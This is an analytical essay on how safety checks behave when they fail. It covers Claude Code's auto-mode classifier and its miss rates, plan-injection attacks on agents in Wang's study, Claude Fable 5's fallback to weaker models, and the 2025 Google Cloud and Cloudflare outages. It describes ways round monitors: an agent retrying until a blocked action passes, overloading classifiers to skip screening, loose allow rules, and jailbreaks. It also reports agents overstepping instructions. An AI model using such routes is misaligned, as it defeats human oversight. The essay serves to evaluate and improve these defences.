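Claude Code's Manual mode is a strict check, in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents auto mode as a middle path between Manual mode and skipping prompts. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026.

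With some exceptions, Anthropic gives this order of decisions, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action through.
2. Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder. It makes an exception for protected files, such as its own settings.
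3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way.

Because allow rules are checked before the classifier, a loose rule can keep a dangerous command from reaching it. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any shell command. It keeps narrow rules, though Anthropic warns that even these can let a destructive argument through. A stricter setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a delay. The rules also match text, so an ask rule for `git push` misses the command if Claude puts an option between the two words.

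According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the commands Claude tries to run, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. However, the classifier may lack the information to determine where a detail came from. For example, if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up that ID or invented it.

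A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the slower stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

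In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Under the current rules, a user can clear most blocks by naming the exact action, but no approval in the conversation clears a "hard deny", such as the rule against sending private data outside the organisation.

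### When the classifier gives no answer

A session starts in Manual mode if auto mode is unavailable, whether because the chosen model doesn't support it, an administrator has disabled it or Anthropic has temporarily turned it off on its servers.

The classifier can also fail in the middle of a session. According to Anthropic, if it is overloaded, times out or returns something Claude Code can't read, the action doesn't run. The degradation is bounded because Claude can still read files and edit the project, neither of which requires the classifier.

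The outcome sometimes depends on whether anyone is there to answer a prompt:

| What goes wrong | Person present | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode is unavailable at the start | Manual mode, with prompts | Manual mode; Claude Code denies whatever needs approval, unless the developer approved it in advance |
| The classifier is unreachable or its answer is unreadable | The action doesn't run; Claude may retry | The same |
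| Anthropic's server returns no verdict | Denial; the turn ends after ten such responses in a row | Denial; the run ends with an error after ten |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request | A prompt for that action | The action doesn't run; the run continues |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total | Prompts return until the person approves an action | The action doesn't run; the run continues |

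An unattended run ends after ten missing verdicts in a row, but not after twenty blocked actions. This is a change from Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, which described ending the process after repeated blocks to stop an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. Without that limit, an agent can keep trying until a dangerous action gets through. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, and with twenty attempts it is 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will tend to block the same command for the same reason, but they come closer to it when the agent keeps changing its approach.

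Claude Code sets a two-minute limit on one kind of permission prompt. If Claude proposes to delete something like the user's home folder in a terminal session and the user doesn't respond in time, Claude Code denies the command. After three such prompts expire, it denies further commands of this kind without asking. Sharma and Shah proposed this kind of deadline.

Claude Code is less strict with reports from subagents, the helper agents that handle parts of a task for Claude. The classifier checks each subagent's actions as they happen and reviews the whole job at the end. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note telling Claude to verify the work. The report can't delete anything by itself, but a bad one could mislead Claude into an action that looks harmless to the classifier.

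Denials caused by a failed check are also less visible than they need to be for Microsoft's argument to hold. Claude Code has a menu where users can review actions that its classifier judged unsafe, but the menu omits actions denied because the classifier's answer was unreadable. In interactive sessions, a classifier failure appears as a dim line under the command instead of the red error shown in earlier versions. The dim line makes sense for brief outages that clear after a retry, but it is less helpful when the cause is permanent, such as a cloud account that lacks permission to use the classifier's model.

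### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment published on 7 August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

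The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for such a large drop.

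The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting an employer's database, so 13.6% may be lower than the rate for people doing their own work. The 97% approval rate among real users doesn't show whether they are more careful, because most real prompts are harmless and should be approved. The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the 89% therefore also requires knowing how many harmless actions are blocked, which was 0.4% in an earlier version.

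Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for modest flaws in the design to explain. The experiment shows that auto mode is much better than a person clicking through prompts, but not that it is better than a person who reads each one. Anthropic itself wrote that the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The classifier's 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so attentive people had caught some of the actions that the classifier then missed.

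The company's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

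In a third test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the success rate was only 0.09% even with auto mode off.

### Handing a blocked action to a person

After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks a person to decide about an action that the classifier has been refusing. Testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If users made the same choices and had the final say on every blocked command, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would be stopped. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone.

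The testers also rarely blocked commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. The commands that the classifier misses seem to be harder for people to spot too.

These figures may be too pessimistic about the fallback. The experiment planted its command among routine prompts and didn't test the prompts that matter most here, those that follow a series of blocks. A prompt that follows three blocks is unusual and comes with a history of refusals, and people do take some decisions more seriously than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

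Whether a person should be able to override the classifier also depends on how many of its blocks are correct. Suppose it checks 10,000 actions, catching 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocking 0.4% of the rest. If one action in 100 is dangerous, it makes 89 correct blocks and about 40 mistaken ones, and a person who approves most of the blocked actions will do serious harm. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes about one correct block and 40 mistaken ones, and the same person will mostly release legitimate work. Anthropic expects the second situation and says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

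A human fallback therefore mainly restores capability. It strengthens oversight when the action would otherwise run unchecked, but weakens it when the action would otherwise stay blocked. Starting in Manual mode when auto mode is unavailable has the same weakness. It keeps authority with a person, as the ordering rule requires, but replaces an 89% safety check with one that may be closer to 14%. Users who would rather lose capability can choose `dontAsk` mode, which refuses everything that would otherwise need a prompt.

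*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats human approval as one step that a policy can call for. To make approval more useful, it argues that the policy should decide when to ask and what to show the reviewer. A reviewer given too much context under time pressure may approve a request without examining it. A reviewer who sees only an agent's last action also can't tell whether it completes a series of harmless-looking actions that together break a rule. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this, but the drop from 17% to 5% supports its concern about the volume of requests.

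### Detection and enforcement

A check can detect a dangerous action without stopping it. Let p_d be the probability that the check flags a bad action, and p_e the probability that the system acts on the flag by blocking the action. If flagging and blocking are independent, the check stops a share p_d × p_e of bad actions. For example, a check that flags 90% of bad actions stops 45% of them if the system acts on half its flags, and none if the system acts on no flags. Independence can fail if, for instance, subtle attacks are both harder to detect and more likely to produce a vague warning that the system doesn't act on. Measuring p_e only on bad actions that the check has flagged removes the need to assume independence.

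Availability adds a third quantity. Let a be the share of the time that the check is working. If the system fails open, it stops

a × p_d × p_e

of bad actions. If it fails closed, and is as likely to obey an automatic refusal as a flag, it stops

p_e × (1 − a + a × p_d).

If a check works 99.9% of the time, flags 89% of bad actions and is always obeyed, a fail-open design stops 88.9% of bad actions and a fail-closed design stops 89.0%. As in the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, outages matter far less than the check's errors, unless an attacker can cause them.

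Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, measured the effect of enforcement alone. The experiments used agents that write a plan, criticise it and revise it before acting. In all five agent frameworks Wang examined, the criticism is only advice, so the agent can record a warning about its own plan and still carry out the plan. In the simulated attack, an outsider adds a harmful step to the plan and restores that step after each revision. Wang then made warnings abort the run and changed nothing else, including the auditor.

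On a mixed set of models, the attack's success rate fell from 48.3% to 10.8%. On five commercial models, it fell from 26–58% to at most 2%, and the new rule wrongly blocked no more than one of 50 harmless tasks. These results come from a single-author preprint, but the effect is large and appeared again in a larger test of 200 tasks, where the rate fell from 58.0% to 5.3%.

Many of the remaining failures came from warnings that the software couldn't read. In the 200-task test, the attack still succeeded in 31.7% of runs on one model, Grok-4.3, even with the abort rule on. An unreadable warning didn't trigger an abort, so the agent failed open. Microsoft's engine and Claude Code both refuse in that situation. The same rule should prevent many of these failures, though it would also stop harmless tasks whenever the auditor's output was unreadable.

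Wang also trained a small model to interpret ambiguous warnings. The attack's success rate on these warnings was 15.0% with fixed parsing rules and 0.71% with the model. However, for one type of confusing warning, the model also halted every harmless task.

The formula needs a correction to fit Wang's own numbers. Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71 and p_e at close to zero by default, which implies that nearly every attack should succeed when warnings are only advice and at least 29% when they are binding. The observed rates were 48.3% and 10.8%. Wang attributes the first gap to agents sometimes stopping on their own. It seems simpler to assume that about half the attacks fail even when nothing blocks them. Multiplying 48.3% by the 29% that escape detection gives 14%, close to the observed 10.8%.

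Once warnings are binding, the protection they give is limited by the auditor's quality, which Wang found doesn't follow from general ability. Of ten open-weight models, the one Wang ranks as the strongest planner was the worst auditor. The attack succeeded in 10.3% of runs audited by another company's model, against 4.5% when a model audited itself. Wang attributes this to blind spots that models share because of similar safety training. But all the failures under cross-auditing came from runs with GPT-5.5, so a single poor auditor could also explain them. The comparison between self-auditing and cross-auditing matters for Claude Code, which in most cases uses the session's own model as the classifier when the user's cloud provider doesn't offer the usual one.

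Most of Claude Code's verdicts are binding, since a blocked command doesn't run, but two of its checks produce only warnings. If the final review finds something wrong with a subagent's work, Claude still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. A separate scan of files and web pages for hidden instructions also produces only a warning. In both cases, p_e depends on whether Claude heeds the warning.

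### Checks before and during an action

In the simulations for *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the robot study in which a monitor missed 38.7% of violations, every command had to pass through the governance software to reach the robot. A review of 240,000 logged decisions found none that had bypassed it. Neither this enforcement nor the framework's fail-closed rule helped with the missed violations, because the monitor was running but did not detect them.

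The check before each action did much better, intercepting 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Its task was easier because it compared a declared request with a written rule, whereas the monitor had to notice problems that arose after the robot had started, such as a person walking into its workspace. The two figures describe different violations, so multiplying them wouldn't give an overall rate. Rival methods that checked only beforehand did about as well at that stage but caught none of the later problems.

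The monitor caught 61.3% of violations and missed 38.7%, largely because of the simulation's settings. The researchers gave it a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the environment, and these average 60%. The result therefore doesn't measure how well real robot monitors perform.

A monitor has more than one chance to detect a violation that lasts. If each check detects it with probability s, the chance of detecting it within k checks is 1 − (1 − s)^k. For s = 0.3, this is 30% after one check, 51% after two and 83% after five. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which is false when the same flaw affects every check, as with a sensor that can't detect a glass door.

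Further checks are useful only while there is time to intervene. A monitor that detects on its fifth check that a robot arm is drifting may still stop it before it hits anything, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the first check. Claude Code's order of decisions allows for this difference by generally making shell commands wait for the classifier. Edits to project files go ahead immediately because a developer can review them later and undo them through version control.

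## A less capable model for flagged requests: Claude Fable 5

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the command doesn't run. Anthropic chose a gentler response for Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model launched on 9 June 2026. Separate safety classifiers screen every request, and if they flag one, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. At first, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Opus 5 was answering flagged biology requests, while cybersecurity ones still went to Opus 4.8.

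The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, a narrow part of AI development, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything Fable reads, so a file or web page can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5.

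The switch to a less capable model usually happens because a request has been judged dangerous. If Fable is overloaded or has a server error, the request returns an error message and no other model takes over, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*.

The design is still an example of bounded degradation, because Anthropic decided in advance what a flagged request would lose. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only permitted substitutes for Fable. Unlike the verified backup in an aircraft, neither has been proven safe. Anthropic relies instead on their weaker abilities and their own safeguards. It also tested Fable together with its fallback. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos, the combination performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8 alone.

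If the classifiers miss a dangerous request, Fable handles it with its full ability. In a bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

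### One request through the API

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to Opus is automatic unless the user turns it off. A company that builds a product on Fable uses the API, the interface through which its software sends requests, and must request the fallback each time. For example, if a security firm's software sends Fable a question about whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a web server, and the cyber classifier flags it, the question goes to Opus only if the software requested the fallback.

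If the flag comes before Fable has produced any output and the firm hasn't set a fallback, the software receives a refusal with the category "cyber" and no content. If the firm has named Opus 4.8 as its fallback, the API runs the same request on Opus and returns that answer.

A classifier can also interrupt Fable partway through an answer. If the firm's software displays text as it arrives, the words already on screen stay, a marker shows where Fable stopped, and Opus continues from that point. If the software waits for the complete answer, the API drops Fable's part and Opus answers without seeing it. With no fallback, the API again returns a refusal, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text.

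Opus may be unavailable because it is overloaded or the firm has used up its allowance of requests. The API then returns the original refusal and may suggest a model to try directly. For example, if the classifiers flag 50 of the firm's requests in a minute and its allowance for Opus is 30, then 20 requests end in refusals. Anthropic advises developers to plan for this, warning that otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load".

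These refusals are a form of failing closed, even though the classifier has finished its check. The check cleared the question only for a weaker model. If no weaker model is available, or the firm hasn't named one, the API could answer only by sending the question to Fable, which would override the check. It refuses instead, so the firm loses an answer but the safety check still holds, as the ordering rule requires.

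A classifier that can't run at all would be a more serious failure. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's auto mode stops an action when its separate classifier gives no answer, but Anthropic's guides to the Fable fallback don't cover this case. If Fable answers requests unscreened when its classifiers can't run, an attacker could avoid screening by overloading them, without needing a jailbreak.

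### Working out which model answered

An API response records the switch in three places. The `model` field names the model that produced the answer. A `fallback` block in the content marks the point where one model took over from another. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including the one the classifier stopped.

Some of Opus's answers carry no `fallback` block. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests straight to Opus, because Fable's classifiers would probably flag them again. Nothing is declined on those turns, so there is no handover to mark. If a conversation has ten turns within an hour and the classifiers flag the third, Opus will normally write eight of the ten answers, but only one will have the block. An auditor who counts blocks would conclude that Opus wrote 10% of the answers instead of 80%.

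In Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) recommend `usage.iterations` as the reliable record. They warn that statistics based on the model a company requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. They also say that when a classifier stops a streamed answer before its first word, the retry produces no visible event. In Anthropic's later guide, a `fallback` block opens the answer in that case.

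The API returns refusals as successful responses, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't show them, even if users are getting no answers. Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge. In products with several agents, each agent's requests must include the fallback. Only the agent whose request was flagged moves to Opus, so a single report can combine work by both models.

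### What the benchmarks measured

Independent evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus's answers towards Fable's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some counted them, some counted refusals as failures, and some separated out the tasks that Fable had finished alone. Evaluators who used Claude Code had to search its logs for switches to Opus, because the answers didn't record them.

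| Test | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Score with Opus's answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), run by Vals AI | At least 37.6% | 93.18% | 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks Fable finished alone |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), run by Anthropic | 20.9% | 84.3% | 88.0% for Mythos 5 |

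The minimum share for GPQA Diamond follows from the two scores, because the whole difference between them comes from questions that Fable's classifiers stopped and Opus answered correctly. Opus therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in a result published under Fable's name. The higher score is still useful to customers who have set up the fallback, while the lower one is what other customers would get.

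On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If the flagged tasks were typical, a mix of one-fifth Opus and four-fifths Mythos should have scored about 87%, nearly three points more than Fable did. Changing models partway through a task may have lowered Fable's score, or the flagged tasks may have been harder for Opus. With only 89 different tasks, the gap could also be due to chance.

These scores can go out of date without any change to Fable, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. UK AISI, the British institute that tested the safeguards, has an evaluation tool called Inspect that now supports the fallback and records which model produced each output. Testing is also harder because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because this retention would have exposed its private questions.

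### The safeguard users couldn't see

At launch, Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development differently. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic had deliberately reduced its effectiveness on them. In the original system card, Anthropic described the intervention as "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic promised in its launch post to tell users about every fallback, but the post's list of classifiers left out this category.

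Secondary accounts disagree about what was hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable as quietly sending requests to a lesser model, while WinBuzzer (2026) describes the changed safeguard as one against distillation. Anthropic's own statement of 11 June, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, settles most of this. It describes only the safeguards for frontier LLM development (the building of the most advanced language models) as invisible. Anthropic promises that these will now work like the safeguards for cyber and biology, which were already visible.

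The revised system card corrects the claim about rerouting. The original safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running, and Anthropic replaced it with one that forwards flagged requests to a less capable model. From that week, users could see each time a request fell back to Opus 4.8. The API began returning a reason when it refused a flagged request. By mid-June, Anthropic's developer guide included a `frontier_llm` category that was not in the launch-day version.

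Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause fewer false positives, so the company could release Fable sooner. It called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Hiding a safeguard does have some security benefit, because an attacker who can't tell when it has been triggered will find it harder to work around.

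But hiding the safeguard also misled people who weren't trying to evade it. Someone testing how well Fable could design a training system might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do, and nothing in the response would have shown them the mistake. A visible fallback also gives users a less capable model, but they can tell that it has happened. Sharma and Shah warn against this kind of degraded mode, which people can mistake for normal operation.

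Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Making the safeguard visible partly addressed their objections.

It didn't address an objection from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he proposed that the laboratory with the top model should not use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

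Anthropic's reason for keeping it is that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though the company says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The argument depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than its rivals', which outsiders can't easily verify. Anthropic has since added similar classifiers to a later model, Opus 5.5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

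### False positives and the block on biology

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Evaluators found higher rates, from about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to 35% in Agents' Last Exam. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's because benchmarks contain a much larger share of difficult science and security questions than ordinary use does. Rates also varied widely between users. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could have found the model almost unusable for work while most other customers noticed nothing.

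Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The company defends this decision on the grounds that harmful and beneficial biology can look similar. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and someone developing a weapon can present the same step as medical research. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

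A fallback strengthens that case because it makes false positives less harmful. Suppose the classifiers flag 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and a harmless user loses R when refused. If every flag leads to a refusal, the classifiers are worthwhile only if stopping the dangerous request prevents more than 100R of harm. If Opus's answer is good enough that the user loses only a tenth of R, the threshold drops to 10R. But the attacker gets Opus's help too, so the harm prevented is only the extra harm that Fable would have made possible. A researcher whose problem Opus can't solve also loses closer to the full R.

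On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier, which it said had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, then retrained it. If the mix of questions stayed the same, the launch classifier had caught nearly six requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer for each one it still wanted to divert. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

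The improvement mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company plans to give researchers access through vetting programmes instead of opening those subjects to everyone.

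False positives can now also cost users money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September it was charging for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose these categories because it measured few false positives in them. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier may pay for both the blocked request and Opus's answer.

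## When one failed check stopped everything: the Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages of 2025

Anthropic's classifiers can hold up requests to one model, whereas Google Cloud's Service Control checks the requests that customers' software sends to Google's rented computers, databases and AI models. It confirms that the sender has permission, applies policies and enforces quotas on how much of a service each customer can use. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed around the world because a policy change contained blank fields. On 18 November, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, stopped delivering most of its core traffic because a data file for a machine-learning model was too long. In both outages, one broken check stopped services that were otherwise working.

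### Blank fields in a quota policy

Google's incident report, copied in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to code for a new quota check that Google released on 29 May. Google installed the code region by region so that any fault would appear while it affected few customers. But the faulty part ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and no such change was made during the rollout. The code couldn't handle a missing value, and Google hadn't put it behind a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time.

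The failure on 12 June then took less than an hour to unfold (times are Pacific):

1. At about 10:45 a.m., a policy change with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads.
2. The database copied the change to every region within seconds.
3. In each region, Service Control tried to use a value that didn't exist and crashed. It restarted, read the same record and crashed again.
4. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a "red button", an off switch prepared in advance for this quota check, and finished applying it within 40 minutes.

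Google had therefore released the code cautiously and the data all at once, although either could bring the system down.

Most regions recovered within two hours, but us-central1, one of the largest, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Its copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. Randomised exponential backoff usually prevents this by making each program double its waiting time after every failed attempt and add a random delay. For example, spreading 6,000 simultaneous requests over five minutes reduces the load to 20 a second. Service Control had no such backoff, so engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the load to other databases.

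The crash had much the same effect as failing closed, because requests that Service Control couldn't check didn't go through. But it blocked far more requests than a fail-closed rule would have. An engine like Microsoft's, which catches each error and denies the action concerned, would have refused only the requests whose checks read the bad record. Service Control crashed as a whole, so requests unrelated to the new quota policy failed too.

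Some requests may have received a false refusal instead. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that Spotify steadily returned "unauthorized" errors while its users stayed logged in. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a lack of user permissions. This is unconfirmed, because Google reports only crashes and ThousandEyes could observe the error codes but not the software. If the inference is right, the same bad record crashed some copies and caused others to refuse valid requests. A false refusal is harder to diagnose than a crash because it leads engineers to examine the user's permissions instead of the broken check.

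Many customers couldn't reach Google's AI models, although nothing was wrong with the models themselves. Google's status updates, collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), list the Vertex Gemini API, which companies use to call the Gemini models, among the affected products. The main incident ended at 1:49 p.m., but Vertex AI's prediction service, which runs models for customers, didn't fully recover until 6:18 p.m. Rented machines that were already running kept working, so companies running their own models on them could probably still use those models, while companies that called Gemini through the API lost access to it.

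Google did not post its first notice to customers until about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### Which checks can fail open

Google's engineers ended the outage by bypassing the faulty quota check, deliberately failing open. The company promised to build this response into Service Control by dividing the system into parts so that each function "is isolated and fails open", and requests still go through when a check fails.

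Letting requests through while a check is down suits most quotas. If a customer with a limit of 1,000 requests a minute sends 1,500, Google can bill for the extra requests later or slow the customer down once the check returns. But if the failed check decides who may read a hospital's patient records, letting requests through may disclose those records to a stranger, and no later correction can undo that. Under the ordering rule, authorisation therefore has to fail closed or rely briefly on a recent answer from the check.

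Some quotas also limit losses from theft. Suppose a thief steals a company's key to an AI service that charges 5 cents a request. With a quota of 100 requests a minute, the thief can spend $900 in a three-hour outage. If the quota fails open and the thief sends 10,000 requests a minute, the bill is $90,000. A local ceiling of 200 requests a minute, which needs no central database, would limit the loss to $1,800 and still allow honest customers twice their usual quota.

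Google's report didn't distinguish between quota checks and authorisation checks. Its promise to fail open covers Service Control's checks in general, and Google describes Service Control as the core of a system that verifies both authorisation and quotas. Google also committed to improve error handling and "if need be fail open", but didn't specify when that would be necessary. Google may have made the distinction internally, and isolating the checks would allow it to set a separate rule for each. Taken literally, though, the promise would let unauthorised requests through in the next outage.

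Many Cloudflare products depend on Workers KV, a storage service that relied partly on an outside provider, which CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies as Google Cloud. Cloudflare had moved to a single provider earlier in 2025, which it knew was riskier but meant to be temporary, according to its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025). Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed that afternoon.

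Cloudflare's response depended on the product. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, refused every login that required a person's identity. Gateway, which filters employees' web traffic, blocked connections that it couldn't check against the customer's rules. Cloudflare had designed both to fail closed. For Turnstile, a test that separates people from bots, staff used prepared switches to turn off some of the failing calls and keep websites open to visitors. Bots still failed the test, but this weakened it in a small and clearly understood way, because an attacker could have used one valid pass several times.

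Losing the command logs was less defensible. Access can record what engineers type during remote sessions on a server, but it failed to save these logs for sessions already open during the outage. The ordering rule would have required Cloudflare to pause those sessions or store the logs locally until Workers KV returned. The logs depended on the same storage as everything else, and nothing in Hartman and Desai's account suggests that anyone chose to sacrifice them.

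Cloudflare's AI services also failed. Workers AI, which runs models for customers, failed every request because it got its configuration and routing information from Workers KV.

### An oversized file and five kinds of failure

Cloudflare's November outage began in Bot Management, which uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A data file lists the request traits, called features, that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

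At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the model's feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it began to return duplicate features. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size, but that would give only about 120 features, so the number must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The software had no way to handle a file over the limit.

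Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that passes requests to websites, to a new one. The two versions failed differently, as did the products that depended on them:

| Part of the network | What happened |
|---|---|
| New proxy | It crashed and returned error pages |
| Old proxy | It kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero |
| Access | Most new logins failed; open sessions continued |
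| Turnstile | It didn't load, so most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel |
| Email Security | It delivered mail but detected spam less accurately |

A low score marks a request as probably automated, so websites on the old proxy that used the scores to block bots also blocked real visitors. Websites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. A rule that blocks every score below a threshold also blocks requests whose missing score is recorded as zero, unless the rule's author makes an exception for zero. Customers who wrote rules without that exception had therefore made their websites fail closed without deciding to.

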